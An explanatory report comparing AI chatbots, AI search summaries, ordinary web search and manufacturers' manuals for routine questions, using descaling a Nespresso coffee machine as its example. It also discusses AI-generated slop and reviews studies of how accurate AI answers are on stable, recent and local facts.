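# AI answers, search engines and manuals for routine questions, and what low-value AI content does to information quality

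## How search engines, chatbots and manuals answer a routine question

A routine query is an everyday question with a settled answer, such as the year a bridge opened or how to reset a thermostat. Until recently, most people typed such questions into a search engine and picked a page from the results, or looked in a manual. Since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, many people have asked a chatbot instead, and search engines have begun to show AI-written answers above their results. People disagree about whether AI gives better answers. They also disagree about its effect on the supply of public information, because AI makes web pages almost free to produce, and readers, search engines and chatbots all draw on those pages.

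Some routine questions can be answered with a single fact, such as a date or a name. Procedural questions, about how to do something, need steps in a workable order. Instructions can fail even when every sentence in them is true, because a step is missing, two steps are swapped, or a step is for a different model of the product. Instructions are also harder to check than a date, which a second source will either confirm or contradict, because two correct sets of instructions may have hardly a sentence in common.

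### One coffee machine, four routes

How to descale a Nespresso Vertuo Next, a capsule coffee machine, is a question with a settled answer and a tempting wrong one. Descaling means using an acid to dissolve the chalky deposit that hard water leaves in the pipes. Vinegar is acidic, cheap and already in the kitchen, and the manuals of some drip coffee makers allow it. Nespresso does not, and its *Descaling Guide* warns that vinegar and shop-bought descalers may damage the machine.

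The ranked list of links is the oldest of the online routes. A search engine collects and indexes pages in advance, then scores them against the words of the query and ranks them. The person chooses a page and reads the answer its writer gave. For descaling a Nespresso Vertuo Next, the candidates include Homes & Gardens' *How to descale a Nespresso Vertuo*, which quotes the company's advice against vinegar, and Common Craft's *The Ultimate Guide to Descaling Your Nespresso Vertuo Next*, which suggests vinegar as "a pure answer" and calls the machine the "Vertuo Subsequent". Someone who opens both can compare the publishers, the quality of the prose and whether the maker is quoted. Popular Science, in a guide to AI web search, points out that ordinary search can turn up wrong information too, but that the person searching judges the sites and pieces the information together. The search company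 is responsible for the ranking and the reader for choosing a page, but only the page's publisher can correct wrong instructions.

A chatbot that answers from memory works quite differently. It is a language model with a conversational interface, and a language model is a system that has learned from large amounts of text to produce an answer word by word. During training, the developer's software adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model predicts well how passages of existing text continue. To answer a question, the model computes a probability for each possible next word (strictly, for each "token", a word or a piece of one), selects one, adds it to the text and starts again. For a question *q* and an answer made up of the words *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, the probability of the whole answer is

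P(*w*₁ … *w*ₙ | *q*) = P(*w*₁ | *q*) × P(*w*₂ | *q*, *w*₁) × … × P(*w*ₙ | *q*, *w*₁ … *w*ₙ₋₁).

No factor in this product measures truth, but true continuations tend to be likely because people who write about coffee machines mostly write true things. That link is strong for facts repeated on thousands of pages and weak for the details of one appliance. A model learns the tone and numbered steps of instruction booklets thoroughly because every booklet shares them, but the button presses that start a cycle on one machine appear in far fewer places. According to Homes & Gardens, pressing the button three times within two seconds starts the Vertuo's cleaning cycle, and an orange light then blinks. A model trained on little text about a machine can still produce an equally fluent instruction with the wrong number in it.

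Developers train their models further after this first stage, partly on people's ratings of answers. This generally makes answers more accurate, although it can also encourage guessing when raters prefer confident replies. A current model may well get the Vertuo Next right, because many pages repeat the warning about vinegar, but a discontinued machine from a small maker is a harder case. For both machines, the developer chose the training text long before the question was asked, and nobody selects a source for the answer. The model composes the wording, and the reader has to look elsewhere to check it. The company that runs the chatbot can change the system, but no person wrote the sentence about descaling or tested the advice on a machine.

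Retrieval-augmented generation is meant to fix this. The language model first fetches documents, then writes its answer from them instead of from memory alone. According to Popular Science, the system interprets the query, retrieves relevant pages and writes a reply. Google's Gemini may also split one question into several smaller searches and combine the results, a technique called query fan-out. Chatbots with web search work this way, as does AI Overview, the AI-written summary that Google places above its ordinary results for some searches. In the formula, each probability now depends on the fetched passages as well as the question. If Nespresso's guide is among them, "use the descaling kit" becomes a much more likely continuation than "use vinegar".

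According to Popular Science, a chatbot's choice of pages depends only partly on their prominence in search results, and it may choose a little-known site whose content fits the query better. A page with the machine's exact name in its title, like Common Craft's, fits very well. The model can also misread a good page, merge the steps for two machines, or fill a gap in the documents from its training data without marking the addition. Some systems don't search the web when a question seems to involve well-established knowledge. When the web has little on a subject, an ordinary results page makes that obvious, while a chatbot is more likely to put together an answer anyway and present it with confidence.

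Unlike a plain chatbot, AI search gives the reader citations to check. An answer is grounded if the pages it cites support what it says, whether or not it is true. For example, an answer that recommends vinegar and cites Common Craft's guide is grounded but wrong. An answer can also give Nespresso's correct interval, every three months or 300 capsules, and be ungrounded because the page it cites mentions no interval. Responsibility for the answer is harder to assign than on the other routes, because software selected the pages, a model wrote the sentence and outside publishers supplied the material. Popular Science notes that OpenAI encourages people who search with ChatGPT to check the citations and sources, which leaves some of the responsibility with the reader.

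One company chooses the content of a product manual, writes it for a specific product and puts its name on it. Nespresso's *Vertuo Next User Manual* gives the minimum thickness for an extension cord as 1.0 mm² for the Vertuo Next and 1.5 mm² for the VertuoPlus. A general answer about "Nespresso machines" can easily miss such a difference. Philips asks owners of its espresso machines to select their model before it gives them descaling instructions.

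The manual also covers things the owner did not think to ask about. Someone who wants to know how to descale a machine probably hasn't thought about what to do if the solution gets into an eye. Nespresso's guide includes instructions to rinse with plenty of water for 15 minutes and seek medical advice. De'Longhi, another maker, puts its warning about skin and eyes before the first step. A chatbot can give the same warning, but whether it does may depend on how the person phrased the question.

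Manufacturers state the limits of their responsibility. De'Longhi forbids descalers based on acetic acid, the acid in vinegar, and treats the guarantee as invalid if the owner uses one or fails to descale. In a separate manual, it declines liability for damage from improper use. These terms protect the company, but they also let owners know what they are responsible for. A chatbot's general answer cannot change them, so an owner who descales with vinegar on its suggestion still loses the guarantee.

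However, manufacturers have a financial interest in what their manuals recommend. Nespresso tells owners to use the descaling kit it sells, and De'Longhi also insists on its own brand. Their case against vinegar looks sound, because Philips says that acetic acid and several other acids either damage the pipes and hoses of its machines or fail to dissolve limescale properly. Nespresso's warning against every shop-bought descaler has less support, so an owner might reasonably want a second opinion from someone who does not sell the kit.

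### How many people ask AI

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used an automated system to classify a representative sample of conversations from OpenAI's records. By July 2025, about 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT, and messages unrelated to work had grown from 53% to more than 70% of use. Practical guidance, information-seeking and writing together accounted for nearly 80% of conversations. *How2Everything* (2026), a research project on AI-written instructions, cites the same study for the figure most relevant to routine questions, which is that about 8.5% of ChatGPT conversations sought how-to advice.

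Information-seeking was more common and grew fast, from 14% to 24% of conversations in a year, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study*. The *ChatGPT Study* also puts traffic in mid-2025 at roughly 2.5 billion messages a day. If the same shares hold for messages, that includes some 600 million information-seeking messages and a little over 200 million how-to messages. Neither category matches routine queries exactly, because people also ask about unsettled questions and about tasks with no standard procedure.

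Those shares are more than a year old, and the number of users has grown since. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (August 2026) reports more than 1 billion users. At work they increasingly use ChatGPT to complete tasks, but outside work the largest category is still "asking", which covers seeking information and clarification.

Surveys cover the other chatbots too, though they depend on what people remember and notice. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February for the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*. About half used chatbots, roughly a quarter did so daily, and about four in ten used them to search for information. ChatGPT was used by 57% of adults under 50 and 28% of those aged 50 and over. The leading reason for not using chatbots was lack of interest, followed by worries about privacy and accuracy.

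More people come across AI answers in search engines than seek them out in chatbots. Six in ten adults in the February survey said they read AI summaries in search results. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports from a later Pew survey that by August 77% came across the summaries at least sometimes. It also reports that 59% saw them often or extremely often, up from 45% in 2025. Eddy cautions that the summaries may have become more common, people may have become better at noticing them, or both. Reading a summary that appears unasked at the top of the page is a weaker sign of preference than opening a chatbot.

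People have not simply left search engines for AI, either. *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'* (Kanchwala) reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, claimed AI features were driving the strongest annual growth in search queries in five years. He also said that queries in AI Mode, Google's conversational form of search, were about three times as long as traditional ones. Pichai was presenting quarterly results and had an incentive to describe them favourably, but the growth is still evidence that AI is not simply replacing search. *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (Haynes, 2026) describes AI Mode, AI Overviews and traditional search as becoming one product. A growing number of people now start both traditional searches and AI queries from the same search box.

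### What counts as slop

All of these routes except the printed manual depend on what is on the web, and language models write more and more of that. Slop is low-value content produced in bulk with AI, with little care for whether it is accurate or useful. The word is an old name for wet kitchen waste fed to pigs. Internet users began applying it to AI material around 2022, after the first popular image generators came out. The British programmer Simon Willison helped popularize it with a blog post in May 2024, though he acknowledged that others had been using it well before. Merriam-Webster and the American Dialect Society chose it as their word of the year for 2025.

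Cheap filler on the web predates language models. A content farm is a site that publishes large amounts of cheap material, often how-to articles, to attract search traffic and advertising. In 2009 Demand Media, the company behind the instruction site eHow, was producing thousands of articles and videos a day. Farms of that period hired freelancers, sometimes for as little as $3.50 an article, and in 2011 Google changed its ranking system to push such sites down. Language models have since removed most of the cost of writing an article. Many farms now publish slop, but that term covers only AI-generated content, so it excludes poor articles by a farm's human writers and includes low-value AI content that an individual posts on social media.

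People who spread disinformation want others to believe a falsehood, while producers of slop want clicks and do not care whether the text is true. A slop page about descaling may be accurate, by luck or because its source was. The two can overlap, since propagandists also use AI to produce material in bulk.

Using AI does not make a text slop either. A repair technician might have a language model draft a descaling guide, then try each step on the machine and correct the draft before publishing it. The result is useful, and the checking distinguishes it from slop but leaves little trace on the page. Common Craft's guide illustrates the difficulty. It has "Subsequent" where the product name has "Next", and "answer" where the sense calls for "solution". Such substitutions are typical of programs that swap in synonyms to make a copied article look new, and those programs are older than ChatGPT.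 It is unknown whether a language model had any part in the page, and anyone who counts slop has to make the same kind of guess about every page in the sample.

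## The case for asking an AI first, and the case for keeping search and manuals

Before ChatGPT existed, researchers were already arguing about whether language models should replace search engines. In May 2021 four researchers at Google proposed the replacement, and the following year two academics at the University of Washington published a long reply. Both papers deal with search in general, so some of their arguments apply well to routine queries and others hardly apply.

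### Answers instead of links

Metzler, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Search*, started from the idea that people with a question would rather ask an expert. A search engine leaves them to choose among possible answers, giving them "a rather significant cognitive burden". The researchers accepted that links suit someone who wants a particular home page or an online shop, but they thought the existing shortcuts for answering questions were inadequate. The fact boxes in search results drew on databases that held only a fraction of what was on the web, and question-and-answer sites mixed good sources with bad.

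Their example was a question about the health benefits and risks of red wine. A search engine returned relevant documents with extracts. A language model of the time wrote a coherent reply, but the reader could not tell how authoritative or complete it was. The system they had in mind would support its reply with references, as a good Wikipedia article does. It would draw on authoritative sources, cover differing views fairly and use language the reader understands. If the best source existed only in a foreign language, the system would translate it.

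This was a research proposal by Google researchers, who called the models of 2021 "dilettantes" that were prone to making things up and could not cite the documents they had learned from. In its response, Stanford HAI, Stanford University's AI institute, illustrated the problem with a model's answer that gave the wrong year for the university's founding. The Google researchers also wanted to replace the search index with a single model that stored everything. Today's products have largely adopted the researchers' aim, but not that design. ChatGPT search relied at its launch on outside search providers and material from OpenAI's partners, according to Gilbane's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT search* (2024).

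OpenAI's case for asking an AI first is mostly that it takes less effort. In *SearchGPT Prototype* (2024), the company wrote that people often need several attempts to get relevant results from the web. In *Introducing ChatGPT search*, published a few months later, it also complained of "digging through links". By November 2026 the company was comparing itself directly with Google. *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Adam Fry as putting ChatGPT's search-like queries at roughly a fifth of Google's. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* notes that OpenAI has not explained how it compared the two.

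Google argues that people's questions do not always fit keywords. Google's *A new era for AI Search* (May 2026) introduced a search box that expands to hold a full description of a problem and accepts photos, files and video. Liz Reid, who runs Google's search business, said in the NPR story *Ask AI or just Google it?* (Michigan Public, 2026) that people now type "the question that they really have". This helps someone with a faulty appliance, who can photograph a blinking light and ask what it means without knowing what the maker calls it. Google also lets people connect Gmail and Google Photos to AI Mode, so an answer could in principle take into account which machine they bought.

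Follow-up questions help most with procedures. Someone stuck on the fourth step of a printed guide can only reread it, and someone using a traditional results page has to start a new search and describe the situation again. A chatbot can use the earlier conversation. Since May 2026, people have also been able to ask a follow-up directly from an AI Overview.

### Readers who accept imperfect answers

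AI appeals to people partly because they can get an answer without reading through a web page. A repair guide may bury its one useful paragraph under adverts, a pop-up and a long introduction, and a chatbot can supply that paragraph alone. Some evidence that readers value this comes from research on news. CJR's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026), an article by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, describes two interview studies. Researchers at Northwestern University interviewed 20 people, all of whom preferred AI to going directly to a news publisher. The Center for News, Technology, and Innovation interviewed 53 and heard similar views. People in both studies disliked the adverts, paywalls and clutter on publishers' sites, and they liked being able to ask for context or challenge what they read.

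Participants in the Northwestern study "know the answers they are getting are not perfect," said Nick Hagar, one of the researchers, but for most purposes they found the convenience worth it. They used chatbots to get an initial understanding of a subject and still went to established outlets for deeper research and high-stakes stories.

That policy is sensible for anyone who can tell when a mistake would matter, but people with routine questions sometimes can't. Someone who has never heard that vinegar might damage their coffee machine has no reason to be careful with a question about descaling it. Some of the Northwestern participants also trusted an answer simply because it cited CNN, often without opening the link. Both studies were small and concerned news, so they show why some people make this trade-off but not how many do.

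The relief from advertising may not last. Reid told NPR that fuller questions reveal when someone has moved from researching to buying, so Google can "put better ads" in front of them. Webrazzi's *OpenAI açkladı* (2026) reports that OpenAI is also planning new advertising formats. Steele's *Google spent months pushing AI mode* (2026) links a fall in the value of Google's parent company to disappointing advertising revenue from AI Mode, so Google has a reason to seek more. Ads inside an answer could also be harder to recognize than banners. Carolina Milanesi, a technology analyst, told NPR that someone who asks an AI to find a pair of shoes may not know whether a shop paid to be chosen.

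### What a list of links is for

In *Situating Search* (2022), information systems researcher Chirag Shah and linguist Emily Bender replied to the Google researchers and to two related Google projects. They questioned whether speed should be the main goal of a search system, and argued that people also search to explore, learn and make decisions. They saw no evidence that anyone had asked for a machine that answers like an expert, and called it "a technologist's dream". That objection no longer holds now that chatbots are popular, but their other arguments do not depend on whether people asked for such a machine.

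One argument for keeping search is that comparing sources is part of understanding a subject. Shah and Bender imagined a tenant asking who could help them avoid eviction. The matching pages come from government offices, religious and secular charities, and predatory organizations. A tenant who scans the list learns that several kinds of help exist and begins to tell them apart. An AI answer that combines a few of the pages may name only one or two organizations and leave the tenant unaware of the rest.

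Their example of a 24-hour nurse line is closer to a routine query. In the United States, the right number depends on the caller's hospital or insurance plan. A results page shows the names of the organizations, so the caller has a chance of noticing that a number belongs to the wrong one. The example comes from a friend of Bender's. In *Preserving context and user intent in the future of web search* (University of Washington, 2022), she describes how the friend waited on hold for a long time, then reached a nurse who could not help because the friend was on the wrong plan.

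Instructions can fail in the same way when they depend on a model number the owner has not mentioned, which a human expert would ask for. In 2022 Shah and Bender thought a dialogue system would need "science-fiction level advances" to stand in for such an expert. Chatbots can now ask for missing details. Reid has described Google doing so, for example by inviting people to say what a trip is for and who is going. The objection now depends on how often chatbots ask when they should.

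Shah and Bender also worried that a direct answer sounds final. In 2021, when asked for the ugliest language in India, Google named Kannada, which some 40 million people speak. A good answer would have challenged the question. An answer about descaling with vinegar may give Nespresso's advice or Common Craft's without mentioning the other. The Google researchers had wanted answers to include differing views, but Shah and Bender thought readers also need to know how much support each view has and what kind of source holds it. Otherwise a fringe claim can look as respectable as a well-supported one.

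They acknowledged that existing search engines are flawed, because people who spread misinformation can work their way up the rankings and appear beside credible sources. Sarah T. Roberts, who directs an internet research centre at UCLA, similarly conceded to NPR that Google's rankings have long been inscrutable to users, and said she thought AI would make matters worse.

Shah and Bender conceded that a conversational system could serve someone who knows exactly what they want, as in a simple look-up of the height of Mount Fuji. They made an exception for sensitive subjects, borrowing the case of someone who takes the opioid painkiller OxyContin and asks how many drinks they can have that evening. The question looks like a simple look-up, but a confident wrong answer could do serious harm.

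*Envisioning Information Access Systems* (Shah and Bender, 2024) adds an argument for "friction", a small amount of effort that gives people a chance to question what they find and refine what they are asking. Friction is of little use to someone who wants the time in Tokyo, but the owner of a new boiler may learn more from reading the maintenance chapter once than from asking a chatbot about each fault as it comes up.

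Bender went further in 2024, as OpenAI and Meta brought out AI search tools, writing that "neither LLMs [large language models] nor chatbots are good technology for information access". Her reason is that such models capture only how words are distributed in text. She and Shah had argued on the same grounds in 2022 that expecting language models to do arithmetic or reason about time was a category error. Models have since become good at both, so this argument has proved a poor guide to what they can do. That doesn't affect the objections about sources, since a model may reason well and still not show readers where its answer came from.

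### Who corrects the answer, and who writes the pages

The case for maintained documentation is largely that someone is responsible for correcting it. *Envisioning Information Access Systems* raises the question of what recourse people have when a generated answer is wrong, including people who never used the system but were the subject of false information it gave. A reader who finds a mistake in a manual knows whom to tell, and once the publisher corrects the file, everyone who downloads it gets the correction. A chatbot user can report a bad answer to the developer, but the next person who asks may get the same mistake in different words.

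The Google researchers listed two parts of this problem as unsolved: how to add new documents to a trained model without damaging what it had already learned, and how to make it forget a document that someone had removed. If a manufacturer withdraws an unsafe instruction, a model trained on the old manual may still reproduce it. Retrieval-augmented generation reduces the risk if the system fetches the current edition and follows it.

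Shah and Bender give the example of a University of Utah page that listed things not to do when someone has had a seizure. In October 2021 Google's search summary reproduced the list without the words "Do not", which turned the warnings into advice. The university apparently solved the problem by removing the list and pointing readers to a video. This happened before ChatGPT, with software that extracted text from a page, but it shows that a publisher can have to change a correct page because of another company's summary.

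Having an owner makes a manual or website more reliable only if the owner maintains it. A manufacturer may stop updating the manual for a machine it no longer sells, and a commercial how-to site may never correct its errors. The argument from ownership is strongest for products their manufacturers still support and weakest for household knowledge that nobody owns, such as how to remove candle wax from a tablecloth.

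The last objection is that a chatbot depends on the pages it displaces. In Route Fifty (2023), Shah predicted that sites would lose revenue as AI systems gave direct answers without showing their sources. Most AI search tools now show links, but critics still fear what NPR calls "Google Zero", in which Google stops sending the visitors that shops, advertisers and news organizations rely on. Researchers have since tested the effect on clicks by removing AI Overviews from people's searches in a field experiment.

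There are already signs of this dependence in news. According to CJR, Marianne Aubin Le Quéré found that AI Overviews were shorter and less specific for questions about places with little local reporting, and relied on large databases and aggregators. Many publishers also try to block the software that collects text for AI companies, so an answer may omit material without the reader knowing.

Reid replies that AI replaces only pages of little value. In an interview reported in *Google Says Users Don't Just Want AI* (Schwartz, 2026), she said that a web page built to tell people the time zone in Japan is no longer very useful, but that people still want personal experience and in-depth research. This is convincing for time zones, which are easy to find elsewhere, but less convincing for instructions. A manufacturer has to explain its product whether or not anyone visits its website, but an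 independent writer who tests three descalers and publishes the results may need the visitors. If a chatbot can summarize the results in one sentence, the page may lose its readers even though it contains the first-hand experience Reid says people want.

### AI as a way into search and manuals

A middle position between replacing search and rejecting AI is that AI should help people use existing sources. Reid puts Google in this camp, saying people "want AI and the web". In October 2026 the company added clearer links and more information about sources to its AI answers, which Budaraju (2026) announced in *More ways to connect with the web from Search*.

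Shah and Bender accept a more limited use of AI in search. They wrote in 2022 that "one size does not fit all for search" and called for either a set of tools or one system that supports different kinds of searching. In a 2024 article, they acknowledge that a language model could rephrase a query in several ways to match more documents, which the person would then read in their original context. It could also suggest the name of a half-remembered film, which an ordinary search would quickly confirm. They cite a study of 89 adults in which a conversational agent guided people's searches for health information. With its help, a third of the participants with low health literacy found a clinical trial that met set criteria, while none did with the search engine alone.

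For a manual, this approach would have the AI identify the owner's machine, open the right page and explain unfamiliar terms, while the owner follows the manufacturer's own steps. Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode instead write the answer and attach links to it. Shah and Bender expect an appealing summary to discourage people from opening the documents behind it. If they are right, Google's design comes close to replacing those documents for most readers, however many links it includes.

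### Where the two sides part

Much of the dispute over routine queries concerns four questions that researchers can test. The first is whether an AI now gets simple facts right about as often as a person with a search engine would, which supporters of asking an AI first believe and critics doubt. The second is whether AI instructions are reliable enough to follow without the manual. The third is whether users supply the details that matter, notice when something looks wrong and save their caution for the questions that deserve it. The fourth is whether readers can check an answer against its citations with less work than an ordinary search would have taken.

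## Are AI answers to simple factual questions as accurate as search results?

Most tests of AI answers check them against a list of correct answers without also testing ordinary search results. They can show how often an AI is wrong, but not whether someone who skipped its answer and opened a web page would have done better. Only a few researchers have scored AI answers and search results on the same questions.

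### The Oumi test of AI Overviews

In the best-known test, The New York Times asked Oumi, a start-up that sells tools for building AI models, to check the accuracy of Google's AI Overviews. Oumi ran 4,326 Google searches in October 2025, when a model called Gemini 2 answered the most complex questions, and repeated them in February 2026, after Google upgraded to Gemini 3. The results were 85% correct in October and 91% in February, according to the newspaper's article, which also ran in the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*

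The questions came from SimpleQA, a standard set of test questions that OpenAI built to measure factual accuracy. Each has one short answer, but few are easy. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, OpenAI chose questions that at least one AI model had got wrong in a pre-screening and designed the set for models without internet access. One question is what year Bob Marley's home became a museum, and another is which river is west of Goldsboro, North Carolina.

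Webb (2026), writing for Oumi, explains the method in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*. Software ran each search, took a screenshot of the AI Overview and collected the passages it cited. OpenAI's GPT-5 compared the answer with the one in SimpleQA, and Oumi's own model, HallOumi++, checked every claim in the overview against the cited passages. Staff then checked some of the judgements by hand and found very few mistakes in a sample of 25 correct overviews. That sample is small for a result that depends on AI models grading other AI models, and Oumi has a commercial interest in showing that its checking model is useful.

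Oumi's detailed results for Gemini 3 cover only the 1,609 overviews, out of 4,326 searches, for which it could find the exact passages Google had linked to. Of these, 91% answered the question correctly, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported by their sources.

The newspaper reported that the links did not fully support 37% of correct answers in October and 56% in February. According to Webb, these figures are shares of all the overviews, including incorrect ones, and come from just 158 queries for which Oumi could assess both versions. As shares of the correct answers, they would be about 42% and 60%. With so few queries, each figure has a margin of error of about eight points either way, so the links probably did support the answers less well in February, but the size of the change is uncertain.

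Neither figure is an error rate, because Oumi classed an overview as not fully supported if a single claim in it lacked support, even if the claim had nothing to do with the question. Of the individual claims, 67% had support. Oumi also checked only the passages Google had linked to, so it would have missed support elsewhere on the same page.

The accuracy figure, on the other hand, overstates how accurate the overviews are, because it covers only the answer to the question and ignores anything else the overview adds. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* mentions an overview that gave the right age at death for Dick Drago, a baseball pitcher, but the wrong date of death. The overview would count as correct if the question was about his age.

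Google spokesperson Ned Adriance said the study had "serious holes", objecting that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and that its questions do not reflect what people search for. Google prefers its own fact-checked version, which has about a quarter as many questions. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by only about three points. But that is about a third of the 9% error rate, so faults in the answer key might account for a fair share of the apparent mistakes. Google's objection to the choice of questions is stronger, because a test built from questions that a model had already got wrong is likely to overstate the error rate on everyday searches.

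The Decoder points out that the test also did not establish whether people would have found better answers in the ordinary results. Individual errors suggest that the answer depends on the question. The AI Overview about Bob Marley's museum gave its opening year as 1987, but the museum opened in 1986. Of the three pages the overview cited, one gave no date, another was vague, and Wikipedia gave both years. Someone who read those pages instead might well have got the wrong year too.

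In another case, the overview stated that there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, but the page it linked to on the Hall of Fame's website lists him as a member.

Access to search results seems to remove many of the errors models make from memory. In Google's own tests, Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28% of the time without search. Google and Oumi used different questions, so the gap between 28% and 9% is only a rough guide, but it suggests that much of AI Overviews' accuracy comes from the same index that supplies the ordinary results.

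### How many wrong answers an hour

The newspaper's article also contains a much-repeated estimate that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. Google processes more than five trillion searches a year, and a year has 8,760 hours:

5,000,000,000,000 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 571 million searches an hour

571 million × 0.09 ≈ 51 million wrong answers an hour

This is right only if every search produces an AI Overview. Researchers who ran trending queries through Google in spring 2026 saw one on just 13.7% of them. At that rate the estimate is much smaller:

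571 million × 0.137 × 0.09 ≈ 7 million wrong answers an hour

Both numbers are estimates that apply the error rate on SimpleQA's difficult questions to everything people type into Google, including searches with no right or wrong answer, such as a bank's name typed to find its website. Trending queries are not typical of all searches either. If AI Overviews were wrong only 1% of the time on the questions people ask, the second calculation would give about 800,000 errors an hour. That would still be a lot, but ordinary results also lead people to wrong pages, and a total for AI Overviews alone cannot show which does more harm. Google could get a better estimate by checking a random sample of the overviews it shows.

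### Stable facts

AI systems rarely get very easy questions wrong. In *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025) asked five systems for the capitals of 249 countries and territories: Google's AI Overviews, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Perplexity's Sonar and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Four of the systems got every question right. AI Overviews scored 99.5%. Its one mistake was to give Atlanta as the capital of Georgia, confusing the country with the US state. One version of GPT-4o had the option of searching the web but answered all 249 questions without using it.

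The researchers did not score ordinary search results on these questions, but search results could hardly have been more accurate than the AI answers. Capital cities are among the easiest facts to get right because so many pages repeat them. Most of the stable facts people look up are more obscure than the capital of France but less obscure than the year the Bob Marley Museum opened, so the error rate on them for a system of late 2025 or early 2026 was probably between the near-zero rate on capitals and Oumi's 9%.

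*Evaluating Search Engines and Large Language Models for Answering Health Questions* (Fernández-Pichel, Pichel and Losada, 2024) directly compared four search engines with seven language models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, on 150 yes-or-no health questions. The models, which are now old, answered about 80% of the questions correctly, and the search engines 50–70%.

Much of the gap comes from pages that did not answer the question, which the researchers counted as failures. When they left those pages out, 80–90% of the remaining search results were right, about the same as the models. Because people also skip useless pages, the researchers simulated two kinds of searcher. One accepted the first clear yes or no, which took two results or fewer on average. The other looked for three clear answers and went with the majority, which took about five results. The extra reading did not reduce wrong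 decisions, and both searchers generally did worse than the models.

The models' accuracy was uneven. GPT-4 got only 68% right on one of the three sets of 50 questions, even with the style of prompt that generally worked best. When asked whether evening primrose oil can help treat eczema, it replied that some research suggested it might, contrary to the medical consensus. Giving the models search results improved the smaller ones by up to 30%.

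No real people took part, and these scores do not apply to the models of 2026. But the comparison still depends on how one treats pages that don't answer the question. A search engine looks much worse than an AI if every such page counts against it, and about as good if the reader can skip them quickly. For a stable and widely documented fact, an AI with web access is now probably as accurate as a quick search, and the reader has no pages to skip.

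### Recent facts

An AI's training data doesn't include this morning's news, so the AI has to find it on the web. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), Suzgun, Shen and colleagues tested how well six chatbots did this in February 2026. Each day for two weeks, they took articles in six languages from six regional BBC news services and used a language model to write multiple-choice questions about details such as figures, places and quotations. They put the 2,100 questions to the chatbots with web search switched on.

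Gemini 3 Flash got the most questions right (95.6%), followed by Grok 4 (95.0%). Gemini 3 Pro scored 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%. In 2022, the best systems scored about 60% on a roughly comparable test.

However, people do not normally give a chatbot five answers to choose from, so accuracy without the options is a better guide to ordinary use. On one day in April, the researchers ran the test both ways, and average accuracy fell from 87% with the options to about 71% without them. Gemini 3 Pro lost 11 points, Grok 4 lost 13 and GPT-4o mini lost 22.

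The marking was sometimes strict because the researchers took the BBC article as correct even where another figure was defensible. For example, one article said the India–Bangladesh border was 2,500 miles long, and a chatbot that chose the standard figure of 4,096 km lost the mark.

Most of the errors came from the search step. In 39% of them the chatbot found nothing useful, and in another 33% it found a page on the right subject but with different details, such as a figure for crude oil imports when the question was about all imports. It misread a correct page in only about 3%. Without web search, accuracy on the North American questions fell by 31 to 46 points.

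Suzgun and colleagues could not organize a matching test of human readers in time, so their study doesn't show how well someone with a search engine would have done. People who search for news also depend on what the search engine has indexed, so they would miss some of the same stories. But a person who opens an article about oil can see what it is about, while a chatbot's reply may contain only the number.

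Kirsten and colleagues compared AI answers with ordinary search results on recent events, using the top 100 trending searches from one day in September 2025. They measured how many of the relevant topics each system covered, not how accurate it was. The version of GPT-4o that always searched covered 72%, ordinary Google results 67% and Gemini 66%. The version for which searching was optional covered only 51%. Its answer to a question about how the boxer Ricky Hatton had died was that he was alive.

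AI Overviews can make the same kind of mistake even though Google supplies them with search results. In late 2025 Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. According to the Miami Herald, the AI Overview replied that there were no credible reports of his death, while a Daily Mail headline directly below the answer mentioned the "mystery" surrounding his death. The ordinary results were better, and Punwasi noticed the mistake because he could see them alongside the AI answer.

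On recent facts, a chatbot that searches the web is roughly as accurate as a page of search results, and one that answers from memory is much less accurate.

The systems in these tests are one or more generations behind models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2, and accuracy has been improving quickly. The Decoder reports that in tests by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, Gemini 3.1 Pro's hallucination rate, a measure of made-up answers, was 38 percentage points lower than Gemini 3's. Newer models should make fewer errors when answering from memory, and may also write better search queries and choose better sources. But they cannot retrieve an article that the search engine has not indexed or that its publisher has blocked, so errors caused by missing articles may be slower to disappear.

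### Local facts

Chatbots do worse when only a few pages contain the answer. In the BBC test, failed searches were concentrated on very local details, such as events in a single village. Every chatbot got its lowest score on questions in Hindi, averaging 79% compared with 89–91% in the other languages. The chatbots wrote good Hindi but often relied on English-language sources. For example, BBC Hindi had reported that Indians made up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but chatbots gave the 10–12% figure from English-language reports. Suzgun and colleagues sent all the questions from servers in the United States, which may have made English sources more likely to appear. The Hindi service also carried more local news than the others.

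Questions about voting rules are a good test of accuracy on local facts because they have definite answers that vary by place and change between elections. In *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, Gardner and the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (2026) report on a test of seven AI products before the US midterm elections. The researchers asked common questions copied word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have caused someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

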